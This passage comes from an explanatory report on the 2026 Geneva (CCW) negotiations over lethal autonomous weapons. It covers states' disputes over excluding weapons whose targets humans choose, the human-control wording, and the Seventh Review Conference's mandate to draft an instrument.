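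*Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement to the same talks some years earlier, defended a distinction based on how a weapon is used. Under that distinction, as under the Pentagon's directive, the same missile could be semi-autonomous in one attack and autonomous in another.

The chair explained that the Geneva text's characterisation depends on what a system can do, while the exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack. Under this approach, a missile that can either strike a human-chosen target or choose its own may be covered in one attack and excluded in the next. Rules about how to conduct an attack can accommodate this, but testing and legal review happen years earlier, before anyone knows how a crew will use the missile. A careful state would therefore have to treat any such missile as covered at that stage.

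### The states that saw a loophole

The sharpest criticism came on 31 August, the first day of the final session. In the morning debate, recorded in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan argued that the exclusion could cancel the rest of the subparagraph. It said that armed forces usually define groups by their characteristics. If such a group counts as specific, the text would not cover a munition sent against a whole category of objects over a wide area, even though this is the kind of weapon that led to the talks.

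Brazil objected that the exclusion had no time limit. It accepted that the exclusion was meant for fire-and-forget weapons, which fly for a short time, so operators have a fair idea of the scene at impact. But a munition aimed at a specific target might search for hours or days while circumstances change, which Brazil thought would raise the same problems as autonomy. It proposed also requiring people to determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". In the afternoon, according to the UN transcript, Ireland called the exclusion a loophole and backed Brazil, arguing that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels.

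| State | View of the exclusion on 31 August | Change it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Must be "preserved in full" | None |
| Russia | Part of an "elegant balance" | Only a small edit |
| Israel | A "necessary safeguard" | A clearer sentence on parameters |
| China | Meaningful | Delete the sentence on parameters |
| United States | Close to agreement | Drop a reference to target "characteristics" |
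| Italy, Canada | Acceptable | None |
| Pakistan | Could undo the rest of 25A | Return to the March wording |
| Brazil, Ireland | Lets out weapons that search for a long time | Add time and circumstances |
| Switzerland | "Group" is too broad | "Group of specific targets", plus Brazil's addition |
| Norway | Leaves out weapons that raise concerns | "Group of specific targets" |
| Mexico | Ambiguous | Delete "group of" |
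| New Zealand | Would prefer a less prescriptive exclusion | A narrow reading, plus Brazil's addition |

Austria, Bangladesh, Colombia and Panama also preferred "group of specific targets", as did the ICRC, which feared that people could read "group of targets" as a class, such as tanks in general. In den Bosch refused the change. He argued that if every member of the group had to be a specific target, the word "group" would add nothing and the text might as well refer to targets in the plural. He was right that "group" would be redundant, but several of these states wanted that result, and Mexico proposed it outright.

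The critics got about half of what they asked for. In the explanation of 4 September, the chair accepted most of Pakistan's point about categories, but a statement read into the record carries less weight than words in the paragraph. On timing, the chair's revision adopted Brazil's "time" but not its "circumstances". Requiring people to determine the circumstances might have undone the exclusion entirely, because no pilot determines who will be standing beside a truck when the drone arrives.

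South Africa instead proposed that the text cover weapons that can "positively identify" a target. Norway agreed that weapons should be able to do this, but pointed out that requiring it in the definition would exclude weapons too crude to do so, even though they would be more dangerous.

Norway also questioned whether the exclusion was needed. It saw no problem in covering close-in defensive guns or fire-and-forget munitions, because they raise no particular concerns about human control and so would easily meet the requirements. It would have preferred to cover weapons with human-chosen targets too, and to deal with long flights and wide search areas in the operative rules. This design is better because rules can set different limits for a weapon that acts alone for 20 seconds and one that does so for nine hours, while a definition can only include or exclude a weapon. Norway still accepted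 the exclusion to reach agreement.

### What the text asks of covered weapons

The December rolling text sets out the duties in most detail, and the September report keeps the same broad outline. States may not use a lethal autonomous weapon system that is inherently indiscriminate, or one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other systems, the December text lists measures that states should take:

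- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

States should also test the weapon in realistic simulations, review it legally, train its operators and give them controls they can understand.

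The wording on human control was the hardest part to agree on. The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At the March session, Varella reports, the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations thought too weak. The final report requires "control and human judgment". Britain had favoured this wording because states put measures of control in place, while humans exercise judgment.

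A person can exercise control in this sense without watching the weapon until impact. The chair's August suggestions recognised that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. An earlier draft had also stated that control does not imply constant direct control. Turkey objected when that sentence was dropped, and on the day of adoption it put on record that it still reads the text this way. A commander could therefore exercise control by setting limits on time and area before launch.

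If the Geneva text covered a drone that follows a marked truck, less would therefore change than either side implied. The drone would not need a live video link. A 20-second timer would limit the length of the attack and could also trigger a mechanism to disable the drone. The main gains would be better testing, clearer limits on flight time and some protection against automation bias, none of which would threaten the usefulness of most homing weapons.

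States may have resisted because a weapon that falls under the characterisation now would be subject to any stricter rules a treaty adds later. In August, for example, the ICRC asked states to add a ban on systems that target people and to restore a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which it said earlier drafts had contained. A ban on targeting people would matter a great deal to an army whose drones follow marked soldiers.

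Other provisions became weaker during the last week. The chair deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful systems after states could not agree whether it should read "shall" or "should". Austria told a preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It still considered the agreed elements a solid basis for a treaty.

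The text leaves excluded weapons to the general law of armed conflict, which sets no fixed limit on how long a weapon may home on a chosen target when nobody can stop it. New Zealand asked that the exclusion not imply an exemption from otherwise relevant safeguards. That reading is sensible, but it lets each state decide which safeguards are relevant.

The report does not create binding law, even for the weapons it covers. In den Bosch reminded delegations that they were not drafting a treaty. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements are a technical reference, that they create no new obligations, and that Turkey's acceptance does not make them settled customary law.

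### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. The group had recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The main dispute was whether states would now negotiate a binding treaty.

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported that by August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. During the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

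Even 98 was not enough under the consensus rule. The conference was due to end on 20 November but ran into Saturday the 21st. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States instead gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an international instrument. They left the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished.

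The United States favoured non-binding norms over treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. It had taken the same position at the preparatory meeting in September, where it welcomed the GGE's report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and each state to decide for itself how to exercise human control.

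Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that sought a binding protocol. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve none of the issues the group had left open. The new mandate goes somewhat further, because the group must now draft an instrument rather than just elements of one. Conference president Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador, defended it as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the decision diluted.

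The exclusion for human-chosen targets can change during drafting, because paragraph 25C allows later changes to the characterisation and to the types of weapon included or excluded. Brazil and Ireland can therefore try again to add limits on time and area to the text. But they will need the agreement of Turkey, which wanted the exclusion preserved in full, and of Israel, which considers it a necessary safeguard. Norway told the group in August that it is easier to narrow a definition later than to broaden it.
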